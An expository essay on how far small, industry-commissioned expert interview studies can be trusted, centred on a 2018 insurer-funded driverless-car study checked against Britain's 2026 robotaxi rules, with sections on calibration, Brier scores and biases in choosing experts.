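# Small, industry-commissioned expert interview studies as evidence about emerging technology

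## What expert elicitation is and how its quality is judged

Expert elicitation is any organised way of getting judgments from experts about something uncertain. Governments and companies use it when measurements are missing or would come too late for a decision. For example, they may ask how fast melting ice sheets will raise the sea, how often a valve in a nuclear plant will leak, or when a new kind of vehicle will go on sale. The experts they ask are called domain experts because they have recognised knowledge of the subject, even if no one has ever checked their forecasts.

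The care taken in consulting experts varies widely. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates reactors, use its ten-step *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024). They define the problem, form a panel, give its members a common set of data, train them in judging probabilities, run workshops in which the experts challenge one another, and have reviewers follow the work throughout. At the less careful end, a company or trade body hires a researcher to interview ten or twenty specialists and publishes a summary. This is usually a commissioned study, in which a sponsor pays for the work and sets its purpose. Either kind can be presented to ministers as "what the experts think".

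### Four ways of asking

In an interview study, experts talk in their own words, and a researcher summarises the themes and illustrates them with quotations. The themes might be that insurers worry about who pays after a crash, or that engineers worry about snow. Interviews are good at turning up considerations that the researcher had not thought to ask about. They give no numbers unless the researcher counts how many people mentioned each point, and that count depends on what happened to come up in conversation.

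A survey asks everyone the same fixed questions, usually of more people, and gives counts and ranges. For example, 60 of 100 respondents might expect the technology before 2035, with answers ranging from 2028 to "never". The researcher learns how opinions vary but little about the reasons for them, and cannot ask respondents to reconsider.

Structured elicitation uses a fixed protocol to collect numbers from experts, usually probabilities or ranges, and combines them by a stated rule. The result is typically a probability distribution, which divides 100% of a person's belief among the possible answers. In the lecture *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, M. Granger Morgan, an engineer who has run many such studies on climate and energy, demonstrates the procedure by asking how long a colleague would need to drive to the airport in normal traffic. He asks for the extremes first. The colleague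 gives a maximum of 45 minutes, but when asked whether the drive has ever taken longer, he recalls that it once took 60 and he missed his flight. After a little more prompting, he raises the maximum to 65. He puts the minimum between 25 and 30. Morgan then asks about times between the extremes. The colleague gives a probability of 0.98 that the drive takes less than 60 minutes and 0.65 that it takes more than 40, which together put 63% of his belief between 40 and 60 minutes. Morgan asks for the best single guess last, because people who start from one tend to stay too close to it. In an open interview, the colleague might have said only "about three quarters of an hour", without mentioning the missed flight.

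A forecasting tournament is a contest in which many people, experts or not, give probabilities for questions that can be checked by a set date. The organisers score the forecasts once the answers are known, so each entrant builds up a track record over time. Organisers call the most accurate entrants superforecasters, who now compete with domain experts as a source of advice.

Specialists disagree about what counts as expert elicitation. *We're only in it for the knowledge?*, a paper by environmental health researchers, uses it as an umbrella term for many ways of involving experts in an assessment. Knol and colleagues (2010), in *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, hold that formal elicitation can also address qualitative matters, such as where to draw the boundaries of a problem, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission agrees. Hanea, Hemming and Nane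 (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, are stricter. They call for several experts, no unstructured round tables, and questions whose answers could at least in principle be verified, and they classify informal methods as "simply unscientific".

The broad usage suits a reader of policy reports better because it includes interview studies. But it also lets a consultant who calls ten loosely run interviews "expert elicitation" borrow some of the standing that reactor-safety panels earned through much harder work. Even careful elicitation rests on limited evidence. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* compared the available methods and found a lack of empirical evidence for almost every choice a practitioner has to make. Hanea and colleagues know of no well-powered experiment that compares the leading protocols.

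### When asking experts is justified

Morgan set out his conditions in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*, he recalls that he wrote it after an editor at the journal told him they were getting too many questionable elicitation papers and asked for a commentary.

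Morgan's main condition for using elicitation is that a decision cannot wait for more research and the best existing research and analysis, fully used, would still not be enough to decide on. He says elicitation is neither low-cost nor low-effort, though he acknowledges the temptation to treat it as an easy alternative to serious research. In his own studies, he reworded each protocol several times and usually brought a junior colleague who had just reviewed the literature and could object during a session when an answer seemed to conflict with another group's work. Sometimes the expert had forgotten that work and changed the answer. More often the expert knew it well and explained why he distrusted the other group's instruments.

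Morgan's other condition, that there are people with *predictive* expertise on the topic, is a bigger problem for studies of new technology. He argues that on many topics people know a great deal that gives them little or no basis for prediction. His doubt grows as questions move away from those that natural science and well-validated models can answer, towards outcomes that depend on how individuals and societies behave. Energy prices are a favourite example. According to Harvard Gazette's *Putting the estimate back in estimates* (2014), he told an audience that year that "nobody in their right mind" can predict US gas and oil prices to within 50% ten years ahead. Forecasters had also predicted, year after year, a rapid rise in the price of coal for power stations that never came. The arrival of driverless cars involves both kinds of question. It depends partly on sensors and software, about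 which engineers know a lot, and partly on what regulators, insurers, investors and buyers decide to do.

Not everyone limits expert elicitation as Morgan does. Resources for the Future (RFF), a Washington research institute, ran structured elicitations on economic growth in 2019–2020 and greenhouse gas emissions in 2021, each with ten experts. Both subjects depend heavily on human behaviour. RFF says it wanted the figures to improve estimates of the social cost of carbon, the damage done by each extra tonne of emissions. It also scored its experts using the mathematician Roger Cooke's method, which tests people on questions whose answers the researchers already know.

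Morgan had made the argument for going ahead in such cases much earlier. In 1990 he and Max Henrion wrote that elicited judgments may have serious flaws but are "often the only game in town", a line that Institute for Progress' *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023) quotes. Whether that argument holds depends on the decision. An official who has to put a price on carbon needs some figure for future growth, and a flawed estimate with error bars that reflect its uncertainty is better than an unstated assumption. A minister deciding how to regulate driverless cars can often manage without a single arrival date. The argument also fails where a tournament or a trend model can forecast the same thing, because expert judgment is then not the only option.

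### Faithful, representative, right

People who call an elicitation "good" can mean that it faithfully reports what the experts think, that the experts represent informed opinion, or that the experts are right.

Faithful reporting is the most modest of these. Garthwaite, Kadane and O'Hagan (2005), in *Statistical methods for eliciting probability distributions*, count an elicitation as successful if it represents the person's opinion, whether or not that opinion is true. Even this is hard to check, because the only way to find out what a person believes is to ask, and the asking is what is being tested. Interview studies add another source of error, because the researcher picks the quotations, names the themes, and decides whether "I'd be surprised if it took ten years" counts as optimism.

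How well an elicitation represents informed opinion depends on which experts take part. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants an elicitation to capture the "center, body, and range" of the technical community's views, so that readers see both the typical view and how far informed people depart from it. Morgan stresses that elicitation differs from polling because it needs experts who together hold all the major perspectives in the field, rather than a statistically representative sample. Agreement among eight of ten experts therefore means little by itself, since a researcher who sought the full range of views will have chosen some people because they disagree. This is also why Morgan generally prefers to show experts' judgments side by side rather than combine them. If five experts expect a technology in five years and five expect it in thirty, the average is seventeen and a half years,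 which none of them expects.

Whether the experts are right is a separate question that can be judged only after the outcomes are known, which may take a long time. *Long range subjective probability* uses forecasts about national borders and the nuclear status of countries that the psychologist Philip Tetlock's project collected in 1988 and 1997, and some of the questions had no final answer until 2022.

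An elicitation can report expert opinion faithfully and representatively and still be inaccurate. Morgan illustrates this with the speed of light. Physicists published recommended values with error ranges, which were about as faithful and representative a statement of informed opinion as any field could offer. For more than two decades, those ranges did not contain the value physicists now accept.

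In the University of Cambridge's *Experts Only*, William Sutherland and Mark Burgman complain that policy makers tend to "use expert evidence as though it were data", and they conclude that experts should be tested as data are. An interview study includes no such test. At its best, it faithfully reports the views of a well-chosen group. That is useful, but a reader who wants a forecast needs separate evidence that those views are accurate.

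### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the things to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 80%, about 80% happen. Similarly, if a well-calibrated expert gives many ranges and is 95% sure of each, about 95% of them should contain the true value. The statistician Anthony O'Hagan reports in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019) that in some studies as few as 65% did. Morgan, citing 21 studies with more than 10,000 questions, calls this overconfidence ubiquitous. O'Hagan is a little more cautious, because researchers who write such tests may pick quantities for their surprising values, in which case part of the apparent overconfidence comes from the questions.

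Measuring calibration takes many forecasts. One miss at 80% doesn't show that a forecaster is poorly calibrated, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster expects to miss one in five such forecasts. Even ten forecasts are hardly enough. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 80% to each of ten unrelated events, there is still about a one in eight chance that six or fewer will happen.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts, and lower is better. The score on one question is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. These scores are then averaged over all questions. If the event happens, a forecaster who said 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, one who said 50% scores 0.25, and one who said 20% scores 0.64. Answering 50% to every question gives an average of 0.25 whatever happens, so a forecaster with a higher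 average did worse than that.

Squaring the gap also gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but states *p*, her expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term does not depend on *p*, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so she cannot expect to gain by overstating or understating her confidence.

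The Brier score rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones, as well as for calibration. If 50 of 100 events happen, a forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. Another forecaster says 90% for fifty of the events, of which 45 happen, and 10% for the other fifty, of which 5 happen. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but gets a better score of 0.09.

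### Why nobody can score "it is coming soon"

Calculating these scores requires stated probabilities and an outcome that can be checked. One example is *What will be the spot price per million BTUs for natural gas*, a question on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open about the price on 30 June 2025. The site named the official US data series that would decide the outcome and offered a set of price ranges to which forecasters could give probabilities. The price turned out to be at least $3.20 but less than $3.80, and anyone could then work out the scores.

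An interviewee who says of driverless cars that "it is coming soon" has given no date and no probability. "Probably within a few years" is little better, because people attach widely different numbers to such words. If he said it in 2016, he and a critic could disagree at almost any later time about whether he had been right. He also hasn't said what level of automation he means. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six, from none to full. A Level 4 system needs no human driver within set places and conditions, while a Level 5 system needs none anywhere that a human could drive.

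A taxi company can therefore run Level 4 cars in one part of a city while no Level 5 car exists anywhere, so "driverless cars are here" will be true on one reading and false on the other. To make the remark scorable, the interviewer would have to press for a statement such as "I give 15% to the proposition that at least one in twenty new cars sold in Germany in 2032 will have a Level 4 system for public roads." Most experts would find that harder to say, and some would decline, which is useful to know.

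## One study examined: ten interviews about driverless cars for an insurer

In November 2018 Paul Geddes, chief executive of the British insurer Direct Line Group, launched a study of driverless cars at an Association of British Insurers conference. Direct Line had paid the research consultancy BritainThinks to interview ten experts for the study that autumn. According to *The Future of Cars*, Direct Line Group's press release for the speech, Geddes saw "a clear consensus from the experts" that the technology was far advanced and in some cases nearly complete. He said the problem was the gap between the technology and the infrastructure and public support it needed.

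BritainThinks interviewed each expert for 30 to 45 minutes, or five to seven and a half hours in total. It put five people from industry in an "inner circle" and the other five, who came from politics, the press, the insurers' trade association and a transport campaign, in an "outer circle". The report names all ten and includes the question guide.

BritainThinks said it aimed to learn how industry could better make the case for driverless cars to the public, which assumes that the case is a good one. An expert could still say that driverless taxis would clog city streets, but given this aim, BritainThinks was more likely to treat that as a concern for industry to answer than as a reason to doubt the technology.

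Some of the prompts leaned the same way. One asked where things would "optimistically" be by 2020, so the answer gives only one end of a range. Morgan would also have asked for the other end and some probabilities in between. Without them, a reader of the summary can easily mistake an optimistic date for an expected one.

The experts' main advice, as Direct Line reported it, was that insurers should do more to persuade the public of the merits of driverless cars. The experts also advised insurers to settle who is at fault in a crash, cover new risks such as cyber-crime, and find pricing models that cut costs for consumers. Direct Line had already seen a need for persuasion more than a year earlier. Direct Line Group's *Brits are not ready to embrace driverless technology* (2017) reported a survey in which 39% of people were ready for the technology and 35% were sceptical, and concluded that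 the motor industry would need to "support and educate the public". The experts may have reached the same view on their own, but interviews about how to persuade people were unlikely to show that persuasion was the wrong task.

### The sponsor and the inner circle

Several of the industry experts worked for Direct Line's partners. Two came from the engineering company Bosch and from The Floow, a vehicle-data firm. Both firms and Direct Line were members of MOVE_UK, a project to bring driverless technology to market faster. Innovate UK's *Connected and Autonomous Vehicles CRD Competition Results* (2015) lists a proposed government grant of about £3.4 million for the project. The consortium won an engineering award the same month Direct Line launched the interview study, according to Bosch's *MOVE_UK*.

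A third interviewee, Stan Boland, ran FiveAI, a Cambridge start-up building a self-driving system for taxis and delivery vans. McDonnell (2017), in *StreetWise gets in gear for self-driving projects in UK*, had already named Direct Line as FiveAI's partner in StreetWise, a project to pilot self-driving cars in London, for which FiveAI had £12.8 million of government money. A fourth interviewee, Paul Spence, was McLaren's chief technologist. TRL's *StreetWise Abridged Safety Case for public road trials of Automated Vehicles* lists McLaren Applied Technologies as a StreetWise member, but it dates from 2019 or later, and the company may have joined after the interviews.

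So at least three of the five insiders came from organisations that were already working with the sponsor on driverless cars. People who build the technology are an obvious group to ask about it, and an insurer that takes the subject seriously will tend to know them. These ties therefore aren't evidence that anyone slanted an answer. But the sponsor and these experts shared a commercial interest in public acceptance, and Direct Line's press release named Boland, Spence and The Floow's co-founder, Sam Chapman, without mentioning the partnerships. The outer circle was not fully independent either, since the trade association represents companies that sell motor insurance.

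### Driverless services and the law in Britain in late 2026

At the start of November 2026, nobody in Britain could hail a taxi without a driver. Uber and the British start-up Wayve had come closest, with a service they opened in London on 3 September. It began with 12 cars, on an app with 45,000 other licensed drivers (Kersley, 2026, *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*). Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, had approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year trial. Software drives the cars, but TfL licensed them as ordinary private hire vehicles, so a licensed driver must sit at the wheel, ready to take over, and remains legally responsible for the whole journey (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*).

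Two Acts of Parliament govern cars that can drive themselves. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 set up the insurance rules and told the transport secretary to list vehicles that can safely drive themselves. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 added a fuller authorisation scheme. According to the official *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), a car passes the Act's "self-driving test" if equipment controls it and no individual needs to control it or watch the road, and legal responsibility for how the car behaves changes once the government has authorised it. Ministers plan to bring in the full regulations in 2027.

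Meanwhile, the government opened an early permit scheme on 15 May 2026 that lets companies apply to carry passengers with no safety driver. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency runs the scheme, and in London TfL must also consent. Operators must also register their vehicles as self-driving, and the law firm Shoosmiths expects many to need exemptions from construction rules that assume a driver. By early September no operator had completed even the first stage of the permit process in London. In October TfL still had not said when it would publish its guidance on consent, according to *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), a report by a committee of the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the mayor.

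The government has also missed its own dates. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles set to be on roads by 2026* (2024) marked the passing of the second Act, and ministers later pledged robotaxis in London by spring 2026. Kersley blames the delay on infighting at TfL, technical problems and a power struggle at City Hall. Sarfraz Maredia, Uber's head of autonomous mobility, could not tell the Associated Press how long approval to remove the drivers would take. Lyft and the Chinese company Baidu began testing in the London borough of Brent in July, also with safety operators. EconoTimes's *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reports that they expect to carry the public in 2027 but have not said whether those rides will be driverless. Several cities in the United States and China already have driverless taxis.

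### The claims that can be dated

Five of the report's claims are about when the technology will arrive. The report gives no probabilities for them, but each can still be checked against what has happened in Britain.

| Claim in 2018 | Position in Britain, late 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The technology is "here already or very close to completion" | No stated level of automation, place or date | Uncheckable |
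| Driverless cars will arrive in about 2021 at the earliest | No driverless passenger service | Missed |
| Cars that can drive anywhere at any time are about ten years off | None yet; the ten years end in 2028 | Still open |
| Level 4 or 5 will come within ten years (industry more confident than outsiders) | No Level 4 passenger service yet; the ten years end in 2028 | Still open |
| Level 5 may never come (one view) | No outcome could prove it wrong | Uncheckable |

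The first claim sounds the most definite but is the hardest to interpret. It was true in 2018 if "the technology" meant prototypes, though a minister would have learned nothing new from it. It was far from true if the phrase meant a car that could soon carry passengers around a British city by itself. FiveAI's own StreetWise car was not due to start testing until the end of 2019, more than a year after Boland's interview.

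How to score the 2021 date is open to dispute. It was strictly an earliest date, so a car that arrives in 2030 does not contradict it. On that reading the experts were right, but they would have been equally right to say 2019. A minister or an insurer reads such a date as a sign of when to be ready, and by that standard it is already more than five years too early for Britain. It was a good guess for Phoenix, Arizona, where the American company Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in 2020, so the score depends heavily on whether the experts had Arizona or Britain in mind.

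"Anywhere at any time" is close to the definition of Level 5, and the experts expected cars to reach it by about November 2028. That forecast will probably be wrong. A London Assembly briefing in 2026 described British vehicles as "still some distance from full automation with no human input", and the permits now on offer are for particular passenger services, not for cars that can go wherever a human could.

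The split between the circles is the most interesting of the five, but the phrase "Level 4 or 5" nearly spoils it by joining a modest claim to a very ambitious one. If one company runs a few driverless taxis in one London borough by late 2028, the insiders will have been right about Level 4. That could easily happen, and they could still be badly wrong about Level 5. The result would also be weak evidence about industry experts in general, since there were only five people on each side.

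In February 2018 the London Assembly's transport committee, which is outside the industry, published a report on new transport technology. Local Transport Today's *Driverless cars won't be on the road until the 2030s* (2018) gives the committee's forecast as the 2030s "at least". For Britain, 2030 will now turn out closer than 2021 whatever year the first driverless service opens, because any year from 2026 onwards is nearer to 2030. But if a service opens in 2027, the committee's forecast will have been wrong, while "2021 at the earliest" will remain technically correct, which is one reason to be suspicious of how safe an "earliest" date looks.

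In July 2018, two months before the interviews began, Parliament passed the first Act, which defined a vehicle as driving itself if no individual is controlling it or needs to monitor it. BritainThinks could have used that definition to ask a better question: how likely was the transport secretary to list such a vehicle by the end of 2021, and by the end of 2028? Collecting a pair of numbers from each of the ten experts would have taken a few minutes.

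### What held up

The report is commendably open about who paid, who answered and what BritainThinks asked. Readers can trace the partnerships and notice the word "optimistically" only because it includes the names and the question guide. BritainThinks also reported that insiders and outsiders disagreed about timing. Geddes's "clear consensus" concerned the state of the technology, and the press release doesn't mention the disagreement over dates. A journalist who worked only from the release would have missed the finding most useful to a policymaker.

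The experts were right to raise liability, though they were not the first to do so. The 2018 Act, which the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes as "an insurance framework for automated vehicles", had already been passed when they spoke. The law has since changed a great deal. The 2024 Act dealt with who is responsible for a driving offence when nobody is driving, though much of the detail still depends on later regulations, according to the London Assembly's *How safe are robocabs*. The Uber and Wayve service will not test the new rules, because its drivers remain responsible for their cars.

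Officials still worry about cyber risk too. In June 2026 the London Assembly's *Autonomous Passenger Vehicles* listed attacks that disable a vehicle until someone pays a ransom, and terrorist attacks that cause chaos across the transport network. The experts were right that the risk deserved attention, but no British robotaxi fleet has suffered such an attack, so nobody can yet judge how large the risk is.

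The study's central message, that the public lags behind the technology, has held up less well. The public is still wary. In a YouGov survey of 1,053 Londoners for the Assembly committee in June 2026, 42% opposed autonomous passenger vehicles and 29% supported them. (Direct Line's 2017 survey used a different question and a different population, so the two don't show a trend.) But the main reasons Londoners cannot take a driverless taxi are that the car companies still need permits, TfL has yet to publish its guidance and, by Kersley's account, the technology has had problems of its own. Public wariness may slow progress indirectly, since TfL answers to an elected mayor, but better advertising by insurers would not have got a car through stage one of the permit process.

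Some of the opposition also rests on problems that persuasion cannot remove. The Assembly's committee found that the vehicles on trial could not take wheelchairs. It heard no convincing plan to protect a passenger who is assaulted or falls ill with no driver to help. Private hire drivers told it they feared for their livelihoods, and it doubted that safety results from American cities would carry over to London's roads. None of these problems is on the list of tasks that Direct Line drew from its ten interviews, which dealt with liability, cyber-crime and price. Those are an insurer's concerns, and the experts were advising insurers. For a minister deciding whether to allow the service, the committee's concerns are at least as important.

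## How the choice of experts shapes the answer

For its study of driverless cars, BritainThinks gave half the places on its panel to people from industry. Every interview study involves similar choices. The researcher decides who counts as an expert, finds a list of names and picks some to invite. Some agree to take part, and the researcher chooses which of them to quote. Each step can bias the result, even if every expert answers honestly and every question is neutral.

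### From a whole field to ten names

Researchers usually identify experts by their publications, job titles or reputation, and each criterion selects different people. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Other researchers could apply the same rule and get much the same list, but it misses company engineers who don't publish. Selecting by job title includes those engineers but misses people who have left. Someone who decides that a technology won't work tends to leave, so the current staff of driverless-car companies probably includes few who reached that conclusion.

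Small studies often recruit experts by starting with people the researcher or the sponsor already knows and asking them to suggest others. Referral is a sensible way to find specialists in a narrow field, but the first few contacts have a lasting influence on who is interviewed. Suppose a field is evenly divided between optimists and sceptics, and everyone recommends someone who shares their view four times out of five. If a researcher starts with two optimists, gets two names from each, and then gets one name from each of those four people, about eight of the ten will be optimists on average. By the fifth round of referrals, the new names would be almost evenly split, but this study stops after the second.

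The person who sends the invitations can also shape a panel without intending to. Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley in the US Congress, announced an AI roundtable with academics, saying the debate was ignoring their voices. According to Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*, Khanna did not disclose that more than two-thirds of the academics had ties to large technology companies. The project campaigns against the power of those companies, and its count depends on what it treats as a tie, since a research grant is a weaker tie than a salary. Still, someone seeking views from outside the industry would have wanted to know about these ties.

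The sample also depends on who agrees to take part, and readers of a report can seldom see the effect. *Driverless Futures* (Tennant, Stares and colleagues, 2022) gives enough detail to show it. The study surveyed people involved or interested in self-driving vehicles, inviting some by email and others through posts in two Reddit groups. Of the 74 people invited directly who started the questionnaire, 48 finished its short first part, as did 32 of the 39 who came from Reddit. The Reddit users were therefore 35% of those who started and 40% of those counted as respondents. People who spend their free time discussing self-driving cars were evidently more willing to finish a survey about them.

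Large surveys can look for this problem by comparing how different groups responded, as Grace and colleagues did. A study with ten interviewees cannot do that, but it can at least report how many people declined to be interviewed.

The last choice is which interviewees to quote. An optimist who predicts a date is more quotable than a lawyer who says that it depends on the insurance rules, and a reader cannot tell from a quotation how many of the other interviewees agreed.

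### What 169 energy experts reveal

In *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts’ Confidence*, Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini (2017) measured some of the effects of these choices for energy technologies. They gathered 16 structured elicitations from 2007 to 2011, in which 169 experts estimated the 2030 costs of nuclear power, solar power, biofuels, bioelectricity (electricity from plant matter) and capturing carbon from power stations. The panels ranged from 3 to 30 people, so several were as small as the typical commissioned study.

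Nearly all the experts gave three costs. The best case was a cost with only a one in ten chance of turning out lower, the worst case had a one in ten chance of turning out higher, and the third was a middle estimate. The researchers measured each expert's uncertainty as the gap between worst and best case divided by the middle estimate:

(P90 − P10) / P50

An expert who answers 6, 10 and 14 cents per unit of energy gets 0.8, and a less confident expert gets a higher figure. The researchers then estimated how this figure varied with the expert's employer and region and with how the study was run, controlling for the technology and the level of public research funding the expert had to assume.

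Academics' ranges were about 12% wider than those of private-sector experts. Public-sector experts' ranges were 6 to 8% wider, but chance could explain that difference. In the example, a 12% increase would widen the range from 6 to 14 cents to about 5.5 to 14.5 cents, which would hardly change a minister's decision. The 12% is an average, and the gap varies widely between technologies.

| Technology | Academics' ranges compared with industry's | Academics' best case compared with industry's |
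|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | About 21% wider | More optimistic |
| Solar | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Biofuels | No clear difference | More pessimistic |
| Bioelectricity | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Carbon capture | No clear difference | More optimistic (weak evidence, eight experts) |

The difference in confidence comes almost entirely from nuclear power. The last column shows that people in the nuclear industry had a less hopeful best case than academics, which may surprise readers who expect industry to be more optimistic. Nemet and colleagues suggest that experts rely on the experiences that come to mind most easily, which depend on where they work. Companies in Europe and the United States had built few nuclear plants in the preceding decades but a great deal of solar power, and the two groups agreed on solar.

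The way researchers put the questions had a larger effect. Experts who answered in person were less confident, giving ranges about 33% wider than those who answered online or by post. Their ranges were wider because they were more optimistic about the best case for solar, nuclear and biofuels, without being correspondingly more pessimistic about the worst case. A good interviewer may prompt experts to consider technical possibilities they would not think of when filling in a web form. Nemet and colleagues note that selection may also play a part, since experts willing to make time for a meeting may already have had a broader view of the uncertainty.

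Another difficulty with this result is that, for four of the five technologies, only the Harvard study did not use face-to-face interviews. Anything else unusual about the Harvard studies would therefore look like an effect of going online. Nemet and colleagues recommend testing the result in an experiment.

Comparing experts by region raises a similar problem. European experts' ranges were about 12% narrower than Americans', but almost all the European answers came from studies by one Italian institute. For nuclear power, where that institute and Harvard used the same online questionnaire, the gap was only about 4%, which could easily be due to chance. The 12% gap came mostly from biofuels, where Europeans had more recent experience.

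The assumed level of research funding made little difference to the experts' confidence overall. When they assumed higher spending, they gave wider ranges for solar and narrower ones for biofuels. They also gave lower best-case costs for every technology except carbon capture, where there were too few answers to tell.

Together, these factors accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in the width of the ranges. The rest came from unmeasured differences, including those between individual experts. On a panel of ten, which engineers and professors take part may therefore matter more than how many of each there are.

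The figures also measure only the experts' confidence, not their accuracy, because the experts were estimating 2030 costs. Experts are often overconfident, so wider ranges are probably better, but nobody can check yet.

### Engineers and other specialists on driverless cars

The *Driverless Futures* survey allows a comparison of attitudes to driverless cars rather than of costs. It had 80 respondents in December 2021 and January 2022. Of these, 37 worked on developing the technology, and Tennant and colleagues call them technical experts. The other 43 included specialists in regulation, social scientists and people who described themselves only as interested observers.

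The two groups gave similar answers to most questions. They differed most clearly on whether self-driving vehicles would widen access to travel, which 77% of the technical experts and 53% of the others believed. The technical experts were also more doubtful about letting a human take over for safety, and fewer of them thought that riders in a self-driving car should have the same responsibility after a crash as those in an ordinary car.

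With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap of 24 percentage points in about one question out of forty. The survey asked more than forty questions, so one gap of that size is about what we would expect by chance. But the similarity between the groups is less reassuring than it looks, because Tennant and colleagues recruited respondents from their own contacts and from forums about the subject, and nearly everyone who answered was already interested in self-driving vehicles. A taxi driver or a disability campaigner might have disagreed with both groups.

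Experts and the public were much further apart. Of the experts, 71% said the technology should definitely be developed, compared with 23% of the British public and 29% of the American public in parallel surveys. Large majorities of both publics wanted self-driving vehicles introduced only if most people supported them, but 69% of the technical experts disagreed. Interviews with specialists alone about how to introduce the technology will probably miss the public's objection to doing so without majority support, even if they include a good balance of engineers and lawyers.

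The experts did not always side with the industry, though. In the survey, 77% of them rejected the idea that technology companies should regulate self-driving vehicles, compared with 30% of the British public and 25% of the American public. The experts also split almost evenly on some practical questions. For example, 36% thought the vehicles would cope well with pedestrians crossing the road and 42% thought they would struggle. A panel of ten drawn from this group could easily have had a clear majority either way.

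The survey included no question about when the technology would arrive, so it cannot show whether developers expect it sooner than other specialists do. The industry half of the BritainThinks panel did expect it sooner.

### Do optimists choose the field?

Even a researcher who invited everyone in a field might get an optimistic answer, because of who joins the field. AI Impacts, a research project that studies forecasts about AI, makes this argument in *Selection bias from optimistic experts*. A person's view of when a technology will arrive depends partly on what they know and on their general optimism. Students who already expect great things of AI are more likely to make a career in it.

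Who chooses to join a field can shift its average forecast, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose equal numbers of students expect a technology in 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 years, an average of 30. If those who expect it in 10 years are five times as likely to join the field as those who expect it in 50, and the likelihood falls in equal steps in between, the average forecast inside the field is about 23 years.

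Optimists may also be more likely to speak up. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. Only those who expect it before 2050 include it in their books, so someone collecting predictions finds only the early ones.

AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015, updated in 2020) estimates that surveying a group selected for optimism changes the median forecast by around two decades, and that using volunteered statements rather than survey answers changes it by less than one decade. It also considers other suspected biases, and judges that one of them, a tendency to predict that great inventions will arrive just before one's own death, probably has little effect on AI forecasts.

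The evidence for these estimates is thin because they rest largely on differences between groups, and a difference does not show which group is right. If people working directly on human-level AI expect it earlier than other AI researchers do, they may be more hopeful or may know something the others don't.

If there is a strong selection effect, experts should predict earlier dates than laypeople do. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared 95 predictions and found that those of experts and non-experts were very similar. That would count against the selection argument, but AI Impacts warns of errors in their analysis. Laypeople may also get their dates from experts, in which case the two groups' predictions would match however biased the experts were.

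The *Driverless Futures* survey offers some support from another field. Tennant and colleagues scored general enthusiasm for technology from 1 to 5. Their experts averaged 3.66, compared with 2.34 for the British public and 2.85 for the American public. The experts, almost 90% of them men, scored about the same as the most enthusiastic tenth of men in the British sample. We would expect this pattern from the selection argument, but we would also expect it if years of working on a technology made people keener on it. A single survey cannot separate the two explanations.

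The energy studies fit the argument less well. Industry experts gave a clearly more optimistic best case than academics only for biofuels. If people who stake their careers on a technology were always more hopeful about it, industry experts would have given the most optimistic best case for every technology. The comparison is an incomplete test, because academics who study nuclear power have also chosen to spend their careers on it.

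Experts who are optimistic about their field can also be right. Since AI Impacts made its case in 2015, AI has advanced much faster than most researchers expected. A reader who had added two decades to the most hopeful experts' dates to correct for bias would have made many of those forecasts worse. The selection argument is a reason to check an insider's forecast against other evidence, but it can't be used to work out how many years to add.

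### What insiders know

The case for asking insiders is that they have information nobody else has. An engineer at a driverless-car company knows how often the software fails and whether the failures are getting rarer, while a professor may have only what the company publishes. Nemet and colleagues make the same point about energy, where people in industry work at a different stage of a technology's development from academics, go to different conferences and talk to different colleagues. Industry experts' narrower ranges may therefore partly reflect knowledge. For this reason Nemet and colleagues advise against filling a panel with academics or Americans just because those groups express more uncertainty.

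They recommend a mixed panel instead. On solar power the mix would have made no difference, but a researcher cannot know that in advance.

Insiders' knowledge covers only part of most policy questions, however. In 2018 Stan Boland of FiveAI was well placed to say how his company's software was doing, but not how Transport for London would handle permits eight years later. A researcher can split the question, asking engineers to estimate when a car will drive a given route without help and officials to estimate how long approval will take after that. If the researcher instead asks everyone when driverless cars will arrive, each answer will mix knowledge with guesswork.

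Insiders still have an interest in the answer when the question is split. An engineer whose company needs investors has a reason to sound confident even about the part she knows best. The usual remedy is to interview her anyway and tell readers where she works and what ties she has to the sponsor.

### The UN's AI panel

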